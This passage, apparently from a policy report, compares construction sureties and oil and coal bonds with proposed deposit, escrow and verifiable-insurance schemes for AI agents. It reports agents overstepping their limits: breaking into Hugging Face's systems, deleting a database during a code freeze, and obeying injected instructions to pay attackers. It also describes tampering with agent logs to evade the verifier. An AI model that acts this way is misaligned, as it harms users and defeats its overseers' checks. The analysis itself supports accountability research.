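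Giuffrida and Rovigatti also looked at which firms won contracts after the change. Among firms new to the $100,000–$150,000 range, 15% had previously won only smaller contracts. The share was about 5% in a similar comparison from before the reform and 10% in one from after it. Limited liability companies made up 21% of the newcomers, up from 12% in the pre-reform comparison. The economists infer that sureties had been keeping weaker firms out. But there were only 165 newcomers, and in the journal version they call the evidence on both selection and monitoring "suggestive". Selection probably explains a good part of the benefit, but nobody has measured how much.

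Removing the government's own checks, by contrast, improved time performance by 7.2% and cost performance by 5.3%, mainly in offices with a poor record. *Oversight and Efficiency in Public Projects*, which covers 262,857 US projects, likewise finds that government oversight increased delays by 6.1% to 13.8% and cost overruns by 1.4% to 1.6%. One explanation is that a surety loses money when it approves a bad contractor, while an official loses nothing by demanding more paperwork. Another may be that sureties do much of their checking before the work starts, when it cannot delay the work.

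Private owners, who can choose whether to require bonds, use them much less. Bob Raney, a Travelers executive, said in the webinar that private construction spending exceeds public spending but brings in only 12% of US surety premiums, compared with 54% from public construction. If bonds saved as much as EY estimates, one would expect more private owners to require them, even though some have other protection and large developers may be able to vet contractors themselves.

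Bonding requirements also exclude contractors who cannot get a bond. *Playing It Safe or Playing Favorites* (2026), a law review article, presents what it describes as the first empirical evidence that these requirements keep women- and minority-owned firms out of federal contracting. It accepts bonds on larger projects but argues that the government should reconsider them on smaller ones, partly because contracting officers already have to decide whether a contractor is responsible.

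### Good years and bad years for sureties

A surety's loss ratio is the share of its premiums that goes to losses. For US sureties it was 20.5% in the first nine months of 2025, down from 24.9% a year earlier, according to figures from the rating agency AM Best reported in Risk & Insurance's *Surety Insurers Hit Record Profits, But Federal Infrastructure Boom Nears End* (2026). A low ratio can result from choosing contractors well, but also from charging too much or rejecting valid claims, so the ratio alone doesn't show that sureties choose well.

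The early 2000s were much worse. The loss ratio topped 70% in 2004, according to ENR's *Bond Firm Profits Are Rising Fast*, while many sureties needed a ratio no higher than 35% to 40% to make a profit. Guy Carpenter's *Chart* (2021) shows that losses and expenses totaled 124% of premiums in 2001 and still totaled 117% in 2004. Guy Carpenter, a reinsurance broker, blames fierce competition among sureties in the late 1990s, more frequent losses on large accounts, and poor tools for assessing risk. Sureties had decades of experience by then but still relaxed their standards when competing for business.

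Indemnity agreements also protected sureties least in bad years. An analyst at Conning Research, quoted in PropertyCasualty360's *Conning Finds Rosy Outlook for Surety* (2007), attributed the losses of 2001–2003 partly to a fall in recoveries as claims worsened. Sureties then refused contractors that failed strict financial tests and reduced their exposure to any one company, and by 2006 the loss ratio had fallen to around 20%. These restrictions made bonds harder for contractors to get, for reasons that had little to do with their own work.

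### Who guarantees the guarantor?

A bond is worth no more than the surety's ability to pay. Federal rules have allowed a contracting officer to accept a private individual as surety instead of an approved company. *Combatting Fraud in the Individual Surety Bond Program*, a thesis on procurement fraud, explains that the government wanted a cheaper and more accessible option for small businesses, and that the program became a source of fraud. For example, an individual could collect a fee for backing the courthouse project with land supposedly worth $10 million but actually worth far less, and the agency would not notice unless the contractor defaulted. Contractors that established surety companies have turned down are also the most likely to use an individual surety.

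A surety company can fail too, and the danger is greatest when many contractors default at once. To reduce this risk, the US Treasury reviews sureties' finances and publishes a list of approved companies, known as Treasury Circular 570, with a limit on the size of the bonds each can issue. A surety with an $8 million limit could not back the courthouse alone. Agencies can use the list to check whether a surety has the means to pay, but not how readily it pays.

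Even a sound surety protects the owner only up to the bond limit. ENR's *Bonds on Big Projects Often Fall Short of Full Contract Value* reports that some states have accepted bonds for a quarter or a third of the cost of very large projects, because few bidders could obtain bonds for the full cost. It cites Indiana's I-69 highway as a case where this backfired.

### Which conditions hold for AI agents?

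Surety works best when the parties can define what the contractor has to deliver. A surety can compare a courthouse with its drawings, but the transit law digest warns that full bonds can be hard to get when one company does both the design and the construction, because the surety has no detailed design to assess. An AI agent's promise to pay only companies on an approved list, or not to touch a live database during a code freeze, is clear enough to bond. A promise to manage a furniture maker's purchasing sensibly is too vague to bond, although it may be what the furniture maker cares about most.

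Sureties also rely on a long record of losses. Their trade association collects data from its members by type of project, and Giuffrida and Rovigatti put the default rate on federal construction below 1%. A provider of AI agents may have been in business for only two years and may have changed the underlying model several times, so its early record is for a product it no longer sells. A surety could require access to the agent's logs as a condition of the bond, just as construction sureties have a right to information about progress and payments. This would help because the provider otherwise holds the evidence. But the losses of the early 2000s show that a surety can misjudge risks even with good records.

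The courthouse default cost $1.5 million to fix, not $10 million, because another contractor could finish the building. An AI agent is often easy to replace, but replacing it may not undo the harm. If the furniture maker's agent has sent $40,000 to the wrong company, a better agent won't recover the money, and the surety can only pay cash. Having someone else finish the job would be more useful if an agent failed halfway through moving a company's software to a new system, since engineers or another agent could take over.

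The indemnity agreement needs real assets behind it. Many contractors own equipment, and their owners have property that a surety can pursue. A start-up selling agents may own little except its code and its remaining investor money, and its founders may well refuse to pledge their homes. A large AI company could repay a surety easily, but its customers have less need of a surety to ensure they can collect. They need a promise that isn't weakened by the twelve-month liability cap.

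Finally, a surety needs its bonded parties to fail separately. Contractors fail in waves during recessions, but a mistake at one courthouse does not cause the same mistake at another. If an AI provider had given 1,000 deployers a $25,000 bond each and then released a faulty update, the surety could face $25 million in claims in one afternoon and would have to recover all of it from that provider.

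## Do required bonds protect outsiders from harm?

A construction bond mainly protects a customer that chose the contractor and agreed to terms with it. Oil wells and coal mines can harm people who never dealt with the company. An unplugged well, for example, can leak methane or contaminate the groundwater that neighbors drink. Governments therefore require drillers and miners to post bonds before they dig, and the state uses the money to clean up if the company does not. The neighbors are outsiders, as Hugging Face was when OpenAI's models broke into its systems.

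### Texas makes its drillers post bonds

Until 2001, a Texas driller with an acceptable environmental record could pay $100 a year instead of posting a bond. Others could pay 3% of the bond amount or pledge their equipment, according to the House Research Organization's *Continuing the Railroad Commission of Texas* (2001), an analysis for state legislators. By then, the state had plugged more than 16,500 abandoned wells using a fund supported by industry fees, so careful drillers were helping to pay for plugging wells that careless drillers had abandoned.

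A law passed in June 2001 replaced these options with a real bond or a letter of credit. *Oil and Gas* (2019), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, lists the amounts. A driller posts $25,000 for up to 10 wells, $50,000 for 11 to 99 and $250,000 for 100 or more, or can instead post $2 per foot of well depth.

Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured the rule's effects using its staggered introduction in Texas. From March 2002, each firm had to post a bond when it next renewed its yearly operating license. The Railroad Commission, the state's oil regulator, assigns the renewal months, so firms could not choose their deadlines. For a year, some firms had bonds while similar firms did not yet need them, and Boomhower compared the two groups' output. For firm exits and environmental damage, the study compared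 the years before and after the change and checked the results against drillers in Louisiana.

About one firm in ten normally left the industry each year. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow”* puts the increase in that rate at 5 to 7 percentage points in the year the rule came in, or 7.5 points in the comparison with Louisiana. Small firms accounted for nearly all of the increase. The table shows exit rates among firms that were already producing before 1997.

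| Size of firm | Left in the year before the rule | Left in the year of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% |

The exit rate then fell to 5.5%, below its earlier level, so the rule may have pushed out some firms that would soon have left anyway.

The smallest 80% of firms produced about 5% less oil and gas once they had to post bonds. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Among the smallest 60% of firms, 15.6% of leases changed hands in the year of the rule, compared with 9.0% in the surrounding years. For their most productive leases, the figures were 12.8% and 3.9%. These transfers were concentrated in roughly the last two months before each firm's own deadline, which is good evidence that the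 bonds caused them.

Environmental harm fell substantially after the rule. The number of unplugged wells abandoned by firms that left the industry fell from about 8 to about 2.5 for every 100 leases they had operated. The drop was 65% when Boomhower gave more weight to firms with more leases. Violations of water protection rules fell by about 24%. Blowouts, in which a well releases oil or gas out of control, fell by 69%, or by 51% in the comparison with Louisiana.

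The fall in violations is the hardest of these results to credit to bonds alone. Boomhower measures it from June 2001, nine months before any firm had to post a bond. Firms may have started behaving better early to get a lower premium. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that insurers look at a driller's safety record when they set the price. But the bill also called for new penalty guidelines that would take earlier violations into account, and these could have contributed to the fall.

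The bonds changed small firms the most, and those firms' bonds were also the largest relative to the cost of cleanup. In 2001 Texas paid $4,000 to $5,000 to plug an abandoned well, so a $25,000 bond covered the full cost for a firm with five wells, while a $50,000 bond covered little more than a tenth of the cost for a firm with 99.

Outsiders benefited much more from firms abandoning fewer wells than from any compensation a bond would have provided. Boomhower roughly estimates the harm from an abandoned well at $119,900, of which $109,000 is the risk to groundwater and only $8,600 is the state's cost of plugging it. The estimate depends on strong assumptions about how often wells leak. If it is roughly right, a bond that pays for plugging covers about 7% of the harm. A family whose water is already contaminated would still have to sue.

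### Did the bonds drive out the wrong firms?

Opponents of higher bonds argue that the requirements drive out small firms. Arscott (2025), in *Direct Testimony of Robert Arscott, Ph.D*, made this case on behalf of an association of independent oil producers in New Mexico, and quoted Boomhower's own warning that a bond requirement "can inefficiently exclude some firms". Underwriting costs money, so a bond can cost more than the losses it is expected to cover. Some small operators can only post cash, which may cost them 10% a year or more in lost returns. At 10%, a $150,000 bond costs $15,000 a year for as long as the state holds it.

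New Mexico proposed a bond of $150,000 for every low-producing or inactive well. An operator with more than 15% of its wells in those categories would have to post that amount for all its wells. In Arscott's example, an operator has ten wells, one of them inactive. When a second well becomes low-producing, the operator's total bond jumps from $400,000 to $1.5 million. Operators might plug wells that were still worth running to stay below the threshold. This is a good argument against a sudden jump in the required bond, but a bond that rose gradually with each risky well would avoid the problem.

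Arscott also argues that the best bond is often smaller than the cost of cleanup, because a company that abandons a well can lose its permits, reputation and future profits. Operators carry out about 95% of the plugging and cleanup in New Mexico themselves. Arscott's argument makes sense for a large company with decades of drilling ahead, but a firm whose last few wells are running dry has much less future profit to lose and may also be judgment-proof.

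In Texas, most of the firms that left were of this second kind. A firm in the smallest fifth earned at most about $26,600 a year, so one abandoned well could do more harm than the firm earned in four years. Many such firms could stay in business only because they would never have to pay for that harm. The American Economic Association reports that the small drillers with the worst environmental records left the market. Boomhower finds that the lost output was expensive to extract and may have cost society more than it was worth.

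The exits therefore look more like the purpose of the rule than an unwanted side effect. Some careful firms probably left too, since even before the rule, most of the departing firms' leases did not end with an abandoned well. A bond requirement for AI agents would probably also push out small providers. Because these providers have short records, insurers would have more trouble than in Texas telling the careful ones from the careless.

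### Federal bonds that covered a tenth of the cost

The Bureau of Land Management (BLM), which manages oil and gas leases on federal land, also required bonds, but they were far too small. GAO found that in 2018 BLM held an average of $2,122 for each well. From estimates that BLM had filed when operators went bankrupt, GAO calculated that a well typically cost $20,000 to clean up at the low end and $145,000 at the high end. The share of the cost that the average bond covered was therefore

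$2,122 ÷ $20,000 = 10.6% for a cheap well

$2,122 ÷ $145,000 = 1.5% for an expensive one

Most of these bonds were at the legal minimum. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense (2025), a budget watchdog group, the government set the minimum for a single lease at $10,000 in 1960 and the minimum for all of an operator's wells in one state at $25,000 in 1951. If the statewide minimum had kept up with inflation, it would have been about $198,000 by 2018. Wells also became deeper and more expensive to plug.

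The minimum bond did not rise with the number of wells, either. GAO found one bond that covered 6,654 wells. A bond for AI agents of a fixed sum per provider would have the same flaw, and a provider can add agents much faster than a driller can add wells.

Texas has also let its bonds fall behind the cost of plugging wells. GAO's 2019 report lists a $25,000 bond for up to ten wells, the same amount as in the 2001 bill. For an operator with ten wells, that is $2,500 per well, which was at least half the cost of plugging one in 2001. According to figures Arscott cites, Texas used federal money to plug 663 abandoned wells in 2023 at an average cost of about $33,000 each, and $2,500 is less than 8% of that.

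BLM could demand more than the minimum when it reviewed an operator's bond, but in fiscal years 2016 and 2017 it failed to obtain about 84% of the increases its offices proposed. It tended to identify inadequate bonds when operators could no longer afford to increase them. Officials told GAO that it was difficult to get more money from firms already in financial trouble.

In April 2019, BLM listed 296 of the more than 96,000 wells on federal land as orphaned, meaning their operators had walked away. This low number supports Arscott's point that most companies clean up even when their bond is small. But GAO also found 2,294 wells that had produced nothing since June 2008 and had not been cleaned up. If their operators failed, cleaning up those wells would cost between $46 million and $333 million.

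In 2024 the Bureau of Land Management (BLM) raised the minimum bonds for oil and gas operators to $150,000 for a single lease and $500,000 for all of an operator's leases in a state, and abolished bonds that covered leases nationwide. BLM's *Oil and Gas Leasing* (2026), a rule proposed on June 24 and open for public comment until August 24, would reverse the increase. It would restore minimums of $10,000 and $25,000, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the federal government. BLM has separately given operators until June 22, 2027 to meet the $500,000 minimum, according to its *BLM extends regulatory deadlines for oil and gas leases*.

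In GAO's data, the average statewide bond covered 49 wells. Spread across that many wells, a $500,000 bond provides about $10,200 a well, or half the cost of a cheap cleanup, while a $25,000 bond provides about $510, or less than 3% of that cost.

The Bureau of Land Management (BLM) argues that high minimums tie up capital that companies could spend on drilling, and that it can still raise individual bonds through its reviews. It says it has improved those reviews since GAO's report by adding risk scores and strict deadlines, and that it now requires operators with more than half their wells idle to post a bond for the full cleanup cost. But the reviews mostly failed to get increases in 2016 and 2017, and the proposal to lower the minimums would make BLM depend on them again. Environmental groups argue in their comments that the lower minimums would break the law requiring adequate bonds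 before drilling begins (WELC, 2026).

Political pressure probably helps explain why the old minimums lasted so long. Operators pay for a higher bond immediately, while taxpayers may not benefit for decades. The Bureau of Land Management's *Interior Advances Revisions to Oil and Gas Leasing and Waste Prevention Rules* presents the return to $25,000 as relief from a rule that penalized energy development. A legislature that set a fixed dollar amount for AI agents' bonds could face the same pressure whenever someone proposed updating it.

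### Coal companies that guaranteed themselves

Coal regulators base the bond on the estimated cost of cleaning up each mine, so inflation is less of a problem. These bonds have done better, but some still fall short. GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018) counted more than 450 guarantees that mine operators forfeited between July 2007 and June 2016. The money covered the cleanup in about 52% of cases and was too little in about 22%. Regulators had not yet worked out the cost in the rest.

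But federal law also lets states accept a self-bond, which is a company's own promise to pay, with no outside guarantor or collateral. To qualify, a company must have a record of solvency and pass one of several financial tests, such as having a net worth of at least $10 million. Its self-bonds may not exceed a quarter of its net worth. When regulators approved these rules in 1983, they thought some companies were so financially sound that they were unlikely to go bankrupt.

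The three largest US coal companies, Peabody Energy, Arch Coal and Alpha Natural Resources, filed for bankruptcy between August 2015 and April 2016 (WORC, *Now is the time to end self bonding*). GAO puts their self-bonds at about $2 billion, while Insurance Journal's *U.S. to Hear Concerns Over Coal Mines' Self-Bonding* (2016) gives $3.6 billion, based on securities filings. The companies backed these bonds themselves and could not pay when the states needed the guarantees.

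Wyoming recognized the risk in 2015 and ordered one mining operator to replace its $411 million self-bond, but the operator went bankrupt before replacing it. The state could have stopped the mining, but that would have cut off the income that might pay for the cleanup. It let the company keep mining without a valid guarantee in exchange for a priority claim of $61 million, about 15% of the self-bond, if the company was liquidated.

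The operator replaced the self-bond about 17 months after the order, and by late 2017 all three companies had replaced theirs or were expected to. The public seems to have avoided paying for the cleanup, but only because the companies survived bankruptcy. The outcome was worse for miners' health benefits. House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats (2020), summarizing another GAO report, say that collateral from three bankrupt coal companies covered 3% of what the companies owed for black lung disease. The bankruptcies moved $865 million in liabilities to a federal trust fund.

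GAO asked Congress to consider abolishing self-bonds for coal. BLM had already stopped accepting them for metal mines in 2001, and pointed out that a company sound enough to qualify should have little trouble getting another kind of guarantee. The same reasoning would apply to a large AI company that offered only its own promise to pay for harm to outsiders. The company might well be able to pay, but its promise would add nothing to what a court could already collect from it.

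### Harm that appears late, and wells that change hands

Even a bond for the full estimated cost can fail to cover harm that nobody expected. Coal mining can expose minerals that make water acidic and pollute streams for many years. Regulators are not allowed to approve a mine if they expect long-term water pollution, so the original bond includes no money to treat it. GAO reports that these costs may arise late in a mine's life, when the operator may be unable to pay more.

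The problem would be worse if the harm appeared after the government had returned the bond. BLM releases a well bond once it approves the final cleanup, and it can't use that money if a plug fails later. AI agents could easily cause delayed harm too. If an agent leaves a security flaw in a company's software, thieves might not exploit it until two years after the provider has its deposit back. Holding the deposit longer would help, but it would also tie up the provider's cash.

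A company can also sell a risky well before the cleanup is due. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, find that low-revenue US wells are sold especially often and are especially likely to go to low-revenue firms. After a sale, the wells produce about as much as comparable wells but are less likely to be plugged. In Texas, by contrast, ownership shifted toward financially stronger firms when the state began demanding real bonds, presumably because a weak buyer would have needed a bond too.

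ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry’s Slow Death* describes Remnant, an operator that arrived in New Mexico's oil fields in 2015, filed for bankruptcy within four years and left behind 401 wells. Its leaders moved assets and liabilities between companies they managed. On federal land, the Bureau of Land Management can pursue a former owner, but only for cleanup obligations that arose before the sale. A bond rule for AI agents would need at least a similar provision for former owners, or a provider could transfer its riskiest agents to a company with no assets to lose.

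## How do escrow and deposits for AI agents work?

A deposit for an AI agent works only if a person or program can tell whether the agent kept its promise, just as a bond for an oil well works only if an inspector can tell whether the well has been plugged. Slashing, which means taking part of a deposit as a penalty, comes from blockchains, where this is easy to check. Blockchains are shared databases that no single company can rewrite, and some rely on participants who lock up money and then confirm transactions. If a participant signs two contradictory statements, any computer can compare the signatures, and the network takes part of the deposit.

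Hu and Chen (2026) explain in *Insured Agents* that agents' work is harder to judge because the tasks vary, the records are often private, and people's wishes can be ambiguous. A program can detect that the furniture maker's agent paid a company not on the approved list, but it would have much more trouble deciding whether the agent paid too much for oak. Several recent designs try to solve this problem, and they differ mainly in who judges the outcome and who pays the judge.

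### A $10 currency exchange

The Agentic Risk Standard is a set of rules for holding and paying out money when somebody hires an agent. Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026) explain it with a small example in *Quantifying Trust*. Two of them work at t54.ai, which publishes the standard's code, and another works on an agent marketplace system at Virtuals, so they have some commercial interest in the idea.

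In the example, a user called Andy wants to change $10 into Canadian dollars. His assistant agent offers a fee of $0.50, the provider asks for $2, and the two sides sign an agreement at $2. Andy's fee goes into escrow until the job is done. Escrow cannot protect the $10, because the provider's agent needs that money to make the exchange. An underwriter offers to cover the $10 in return for a $0.20 premium from Andy and $1 of collateral from the provider. The provider's agent then receives the $10, makes the exchange and submits the bank's receipt. An evaluator compares the receipt with the agreement.

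Suppose the agent sends the $10 to the wrong account, nobody can recover it, and the policy covers the whole amount. Andy gets his fee back. The first $1 of his loss comes from the provider's collateral, and the underwriter pays the other $9.

| Party | If the exchange succeeds | If the $10 is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Andy | Pays $2.20 and gets his Canadian dollars | Loses the $0.20 premium |
| Provider | Earns $2 and gets its $1 back | Loses $1 and earns no fee |
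| Underwriter | Earns $0.20 | Loses $8.80 |

If Andy declines to pay the premium, or the provider refuses to post the collateral, Andy can still go ahead at his own risk. If there is a failure, he gets the $2 fee back but loses the whole $10.

The underwriter bears most of the loss, so it needs to know how often such exchanges fail. A $0.20 premium covers its average payout only if the failure rate is below about 2.2%. The $1 of collateral would not deter a thief, because a provider that kept the $10 and was certain to be caught would lose its collateral and fee but still be $7 better off than if it had done the job. Removing that gain would take at least $8 of collateral. The underwriter therefore has to vet providers to keep dishonest ones out, or sue them afterward.

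The evaluator's decision determines what happens to the fee, the collateral and any claim. A bank receipt makes that decision fairly easy for a currency exchange, but whether an agent prepared a tax return competently could be a matter of opinion. The standard lets its users choose the evaluator and defines no payment to the evaluator.

### Fewer failures, but no better agents

*Quantifying Trust* tests the standard in a simulation of 5,000 jobs. The chance of failure varies by job and averages 15%. Users buy cover if the premium looks smaller than their expected loss. Riskier jobs require more collateral, and providers become less willing to post it as the amount rises. If a provider refuses, the user cancels the job half the time and otherwise goes ahead without cover.

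When the underwriter charged only its expected payout, users bought cover for 44.6% of jobs and lost 61% less than without the scheme. With a 100% markup, they bought cover for 12.6% of jobs and lost 24% less than without it. The underwriter went broke without a markup, finishing $1,412 in the red, but finished $3,419 ahead with a 10% markup. Premiums equal to the expected payout give an expected profit of zero, so the loss was probably due to chance, though a real underwriter would also have salaries to pay.

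The 61% excludes the premiums users paid. Without a markup, those premiums equal the underwriter's expected payouts, so users as a group largely pay for their own compensation in advance. Cover still protects an unlucky user from a large loss, but users as a group gain mainly because providers forfeit collateral and some risky jobs never run.

The number of failures also fell by 12% to 23%, depending on the markup, because providers refused to post large amounts of collateral for risky jobs and some users then canceled. This can be useful, and sureties do something similar when they turn away weak contractors. But the simulation assumes a fixed failure rate for each job, so it cannot show whether collateral would make providers more careful, for example by persuading them to buy a safeguard.

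User losses fell the most, by up to 91%, when the underwriter failed to recognize risky jobs and charged too little for them. When it missed every risk, users bought cover for 82% of jobs and the underwriter ended with a deficit of $67,483. The simulation still counts covered users as fully repaid, but in practice an underwriter that had run out of money would have left many of them unpaid. Hua, Peng and colleagues describe estimating risk, rather than handling payments, as the bottleneck.

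### A promise written as code

In verifiable agent insurance, the provider puts up a fixed sum of its own, so nobody has to price the risk. Despite the name, no insurer is involved. This is the Carnegie Mellon design by Cheng Hua and colleagues (a different Hua, Wenyue Hua, led *Quantifying Trust*). For the furniture maker's purchasing agent, it would work as follows.

1. The provider writes its promise as a program that reports a violation if the agent pays a company that is not on the approved list. It sets a payout of, say, $5,000 and locks a reserve of $50,000 in a smart contract, which is a program on a blockchain that holds money and releases it under fixed rules. The provider cannot change the promise afterward, only register a new one.
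2. While the agent works, recording software logs its tool calls, meaning its requests to other programs such as a payment system. The software also logs any permission the user gives.
3. After each entry, the software signs a digital fingerprint of the log and sends it to the furniture maker. It also posts fingerprints to the blockchain from time to time. The log stays with the provider because it may contain private data, but any later change to it would no longer match the fingerprint.
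4. The furniture maker notices the wrong payment, files a challenge and posts a bond. The smart contract sets aside $5,000 from the reserve.
5. The provider has three days to send the log to a verifier, which checks it against the fingerprints and runs the program.
6. If the program finds a violation, the furniture maker receives the $5,000 and gets its bond back. If it finds none, the provider keeps the bond.

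The furniture maker also wins if the log is missing or doesn't match the fingerprints. This rule addresses one of the main weaknesses of ordinary claims, that the provider holds the evidence. But it also means a payout doesn't prove the agent did anything wrong, since the provider may have lost the file.

Hua and colleagues tried the system on Base, a working blockchain network built on Ethereum, with 16 challenges of their own. In two of them, the provider deleted a forbidden action from the log before posting the final fingerprint. The provider won when the user had kept no signed fingerprint and lost when the user had kept one. A deployer would therefore need software that saves the signed fingerprints. Filing a challenge cost about half a cent in network fees, and recording a session less than one cent.

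### How often the system catches a violation

The system can detect only what is in the log. To measure how much it would miss, Hua and colleagues ran agents through three sets of test tasks. AgentDojo exposes agents to an attacker's hidden instructions, such as to send money to the attacker's account. In τ³-bench, agents serve airline and retail customers under company rules, such as getting confirmation before changing a booking. ClawsBench covers office work such as sharing files. The researchers repeated the last two sets with better records. In τ³-bench, for example, the agent could use a separate approval step that logged exactly what the customer had agreed to.

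| Test | Runs with a violation | Detected with ordinary records | Detected with better records |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 427 | 399 (93.4%) | Not retested |
| τ³-bench | 274 | 49 (17.9%) | 164 (59.9%) |
| ClawsBench | 8 | 3 (37.5%) | 3 (37.5%) |
| All | 709 | 451 (63.6%) | 566 (79.8%), reusing the AgentDojo result |

False alarms occurred in 20 of 298 runs without a violation (6.7%), or 22 (7.4%) with the better records.

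The overall detection rates depend heavily on the mix of tests, since AgentDojo supplied 60% of the violations. The log records a payment to an attacker's account with a named recipient, but a customer's consent may be a sentence in a chat, which a simple program cannot interpret. The 17.9% and 59.9% are therefore more relevant than the overall figures to someone buying a customer-service agent. Even with better records, the system missed 81 runs that required checking whether the agent's statements to a customer had any basis in what the customer or the tools had provided.

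The count of violations is uncertain. Three AI models labeled the τ³-bench and ClawsBench runs by majority vote, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 runs from each benchmark against human labels. The AI and human labels agreed on 27 of the τ³-bench runs and 24 of the ClawsBench runs. But in the ClawsBench sample, the AI models caught only one of the five violations that the humans found. With so few violations, the 37.5% is very weak evidence of how the system would perform in an office.

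### When most alarms are false

Violations were also far more common in these tests than they would be in a business that kept using its agent. On τ³-bench, about 84% of runs contained one. Suppose instead that an agent breaks a promise in 2% of its sessions, and that somebody checks all of 10,000 sessions. The system would catch about 127 of the 200 sessions with a violation. It would also flag 6.7% of the 9,800 clean sessions, or about 657. The share of flags that are real would be

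(0.02 × 0.636) ÷ (0.02 × 0.636 + 0.98 × 0.067) ≈ 16%

With the better records, the share rises only to about 18%, because the system catches more violations but also raises more false alarms. If each flag led to a $100 payout, the provider would pay about $12,700 for real violations and $65,700 for false alarms. It would have to recover that money through its prices.

In practice, most users would file a claim only after noticing something wrong, so a larger share of claims would be genuine than if users challenged every session. The user's bond is supposed to discourage unfounded claims, but the design requires only that it be more than zero. At the rates in this example, 7.8% of all sessions would produce a payout, so a user could profit from challenging sessions at random unless the bond was at least 8.5% of the payout.

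A larger bond would not stop a user who knew what causes false alarms. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to email hotel details to his wife and types her address in the request. The system flags the email because her address is not on the approved list. Anyone who noticed this could collect a payout by making an ordinary request. Requests like this, where the permission appears only in free text, caused 15 of the 22 false alarms. Providers could prevent many of these by having users confirm recipients through a form.

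### What the verifier has to take on trust

The design covers only rules that a program can check from the log. Hua and colleagues considered nine real incidents and found one that did not fit the design at all, in which an agent published an article that its target called a "hit piece". No program could determine whether the article was defamatory. The Replit deletion could have fitted if Replit had registered its database tool as destructive and recorded that nobody had approved its use. But when an agent types commands directly into a computer's operating system, the log may show the command but not which files it deleted.

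The provider also has to install the recording software honestly, because the fingerprints reveal changes to the log but not actions that were never recorded. An agent could escape detection by handing work to another agent that has no recorder.

The scheme also depends on an honest verifier, which in the prototype is a trusted independent party that runs the program and reports the result. Hua and colleagues suggest that a cryptographic proof could eventually replace this party, which would remove most of the need for trust when the rules are objective. The design specifies no fee for the verifier, so a real scheme would have to decide whether the provider, the user or the losing side pays. If the verifier never responds, the user can withdraw the claim after ten days and recover the bond, but receives no payout.

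A dishonest provider could take back its own reserve. If it found a reliable way to make its agent break the promise, it could pose as a user, trigger the violation repeatedly and collect the payouts before real customers filed claims. In the furniture maker's example, ten such claims would empty the $50,000 reserve. Anyone could see on the blockchain that the reserve was gone, and the provider's reputation would suffer, but this matters little to a provider that is about to close.

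The same ten-claim limit applies to honest providers. The smart contract pays claims in the order users file them, and claims after the tenth wait until somebody adds money. If a faulty update made the agent pay the wrong companies for 200 customers in one afternoon, 190 of those customers might wait indefinitely.

### Repairing the damage before paying for it

*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a system called Recourse that first attempts a repair and then pays for whatever damage remains, so the payout depends on the size of the loss rather than being fixed. For example, before an agent may delete database records, its operator registers a way to restore them, a formula for the payout and a deposit. If the agent deletes too much, the software restores a saved copy, then measures how many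 rows are still missing and how long the database was down. The formula uses those figures to calculate the payment. In this example, the payment is capped at $1,000 and backed by a $10,000 deposit.

This would have suited Lemkin's case, since the database turned out to be recoverable, but it would not help the furniture maker, because Recourse excludes irreversible transfers. Recourse also excludes leaked data, which cannot be made private again.

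Tests of Recourse used mostly artificial failures. Across repeated runs, it cut uncompensated harm by about 50% compared with a system that only checked permissions and attempted repairs. In one set of results, uncompensated harm fell from 5,000 units to 2,470. Recourse allowed fewer harmful actions to run, which accounted for 1,332 units of the drop, and compensation accounted for the other 1,198. An ordinary escrow company using the same payout formula achieved the same reduction. The blockchain's advantage is that the operator cannot keep the money after losing a claim, which matters only if the deployer would not trust an escrow company.

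Recourse lets a routine claim succeed unless somebody disputes it within a set period, rather than having a single judge decide it. A challenger who is right wins the claimant's bond. Outside parties who look for false claims, called watchers, therefore earn money only when they find one. Suppose checking a claim costs $20, a successful challenge earns $100, and one claim in 20 is inflated. A watcher would spend $400 on average to earn $100, so nobody would watch. When Bindschaedler and colleagues simulated inflated claims that nobody challenged, losses rose about fivefold, from 3,782 units to 18,853.

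Disputed claims and claims with weak evidence go to an arbitrator. The side that requests arbitration pays the fee, and the loser is supposed to reimburse the winner. Claims can be settled automatically only with evidence that anyone can check or that comes from someone other than the operator, such as a signed record from the company hosting the database. In the tests with real database and code-storage software, the only evidence came from the operator's own system, so the prototype would probably need arbitrators often.

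### Giving the insurer a reason to check

Hu and Chen propose that an insurer put up the deposit instead of the provider. The provider pays a premium and gives the insurer private access to the agent's logs. The insurer loses its own money if the agent misbehaves, so it has a reason to examine the agent before covering it and to keep monitoring it afterward. Several specialists could share the work. One could test whether attackers can manipulate the agent, and another could check its spending limits.

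When a user files a claim, the insurer is the first judge, even though it has to pay if the claim is valid. If it refuses, the user can post a bond and take the claim to an outside verifier. The insurer must post a matching bond, and the loser forfeits its bond and pays the verifier's fee. Hu and Chen prove that honest behavior is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by departing from it, under three conditions. The user must have enough to gain from a valid claim to justify the verifier's fee, the insurer's deposit must cover the loss, and

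the provider's deposit + the value of its future business > its gain from misconduct

This resembles the earlier deterrence condition with detection certain, because the proof assumes that the verifier never makes a mistake. Suppose a claim is worth $5,000, each side posts a $1,000 bond, and the loser forfeits its bond to the winner and pays the verifier's $500 fee. A user with a valid claim would gain $6,000 by winning and lose $1,500 by losing. If the verifier recognized only 18% of valid claims, as the coded promises did in the customer-service tests, the user would lose $150 on average by pursuing one. The insurer could then refuse valid claims and expect most users to give up. The scheme tolerates missed violations better than false alarms in this example, because valid claims would remain worth pursuing until the verifier missed more than 80% of them, whereas false claims would become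 profitable once it wrongly accepted more than 20%.

*Insured Agents* is a short theoretical proposal with no experiment. It acknowledges that insurers could collude with providers, and that agents built on the same AI model could fail together.

### Ethereum's escrow with a single judge

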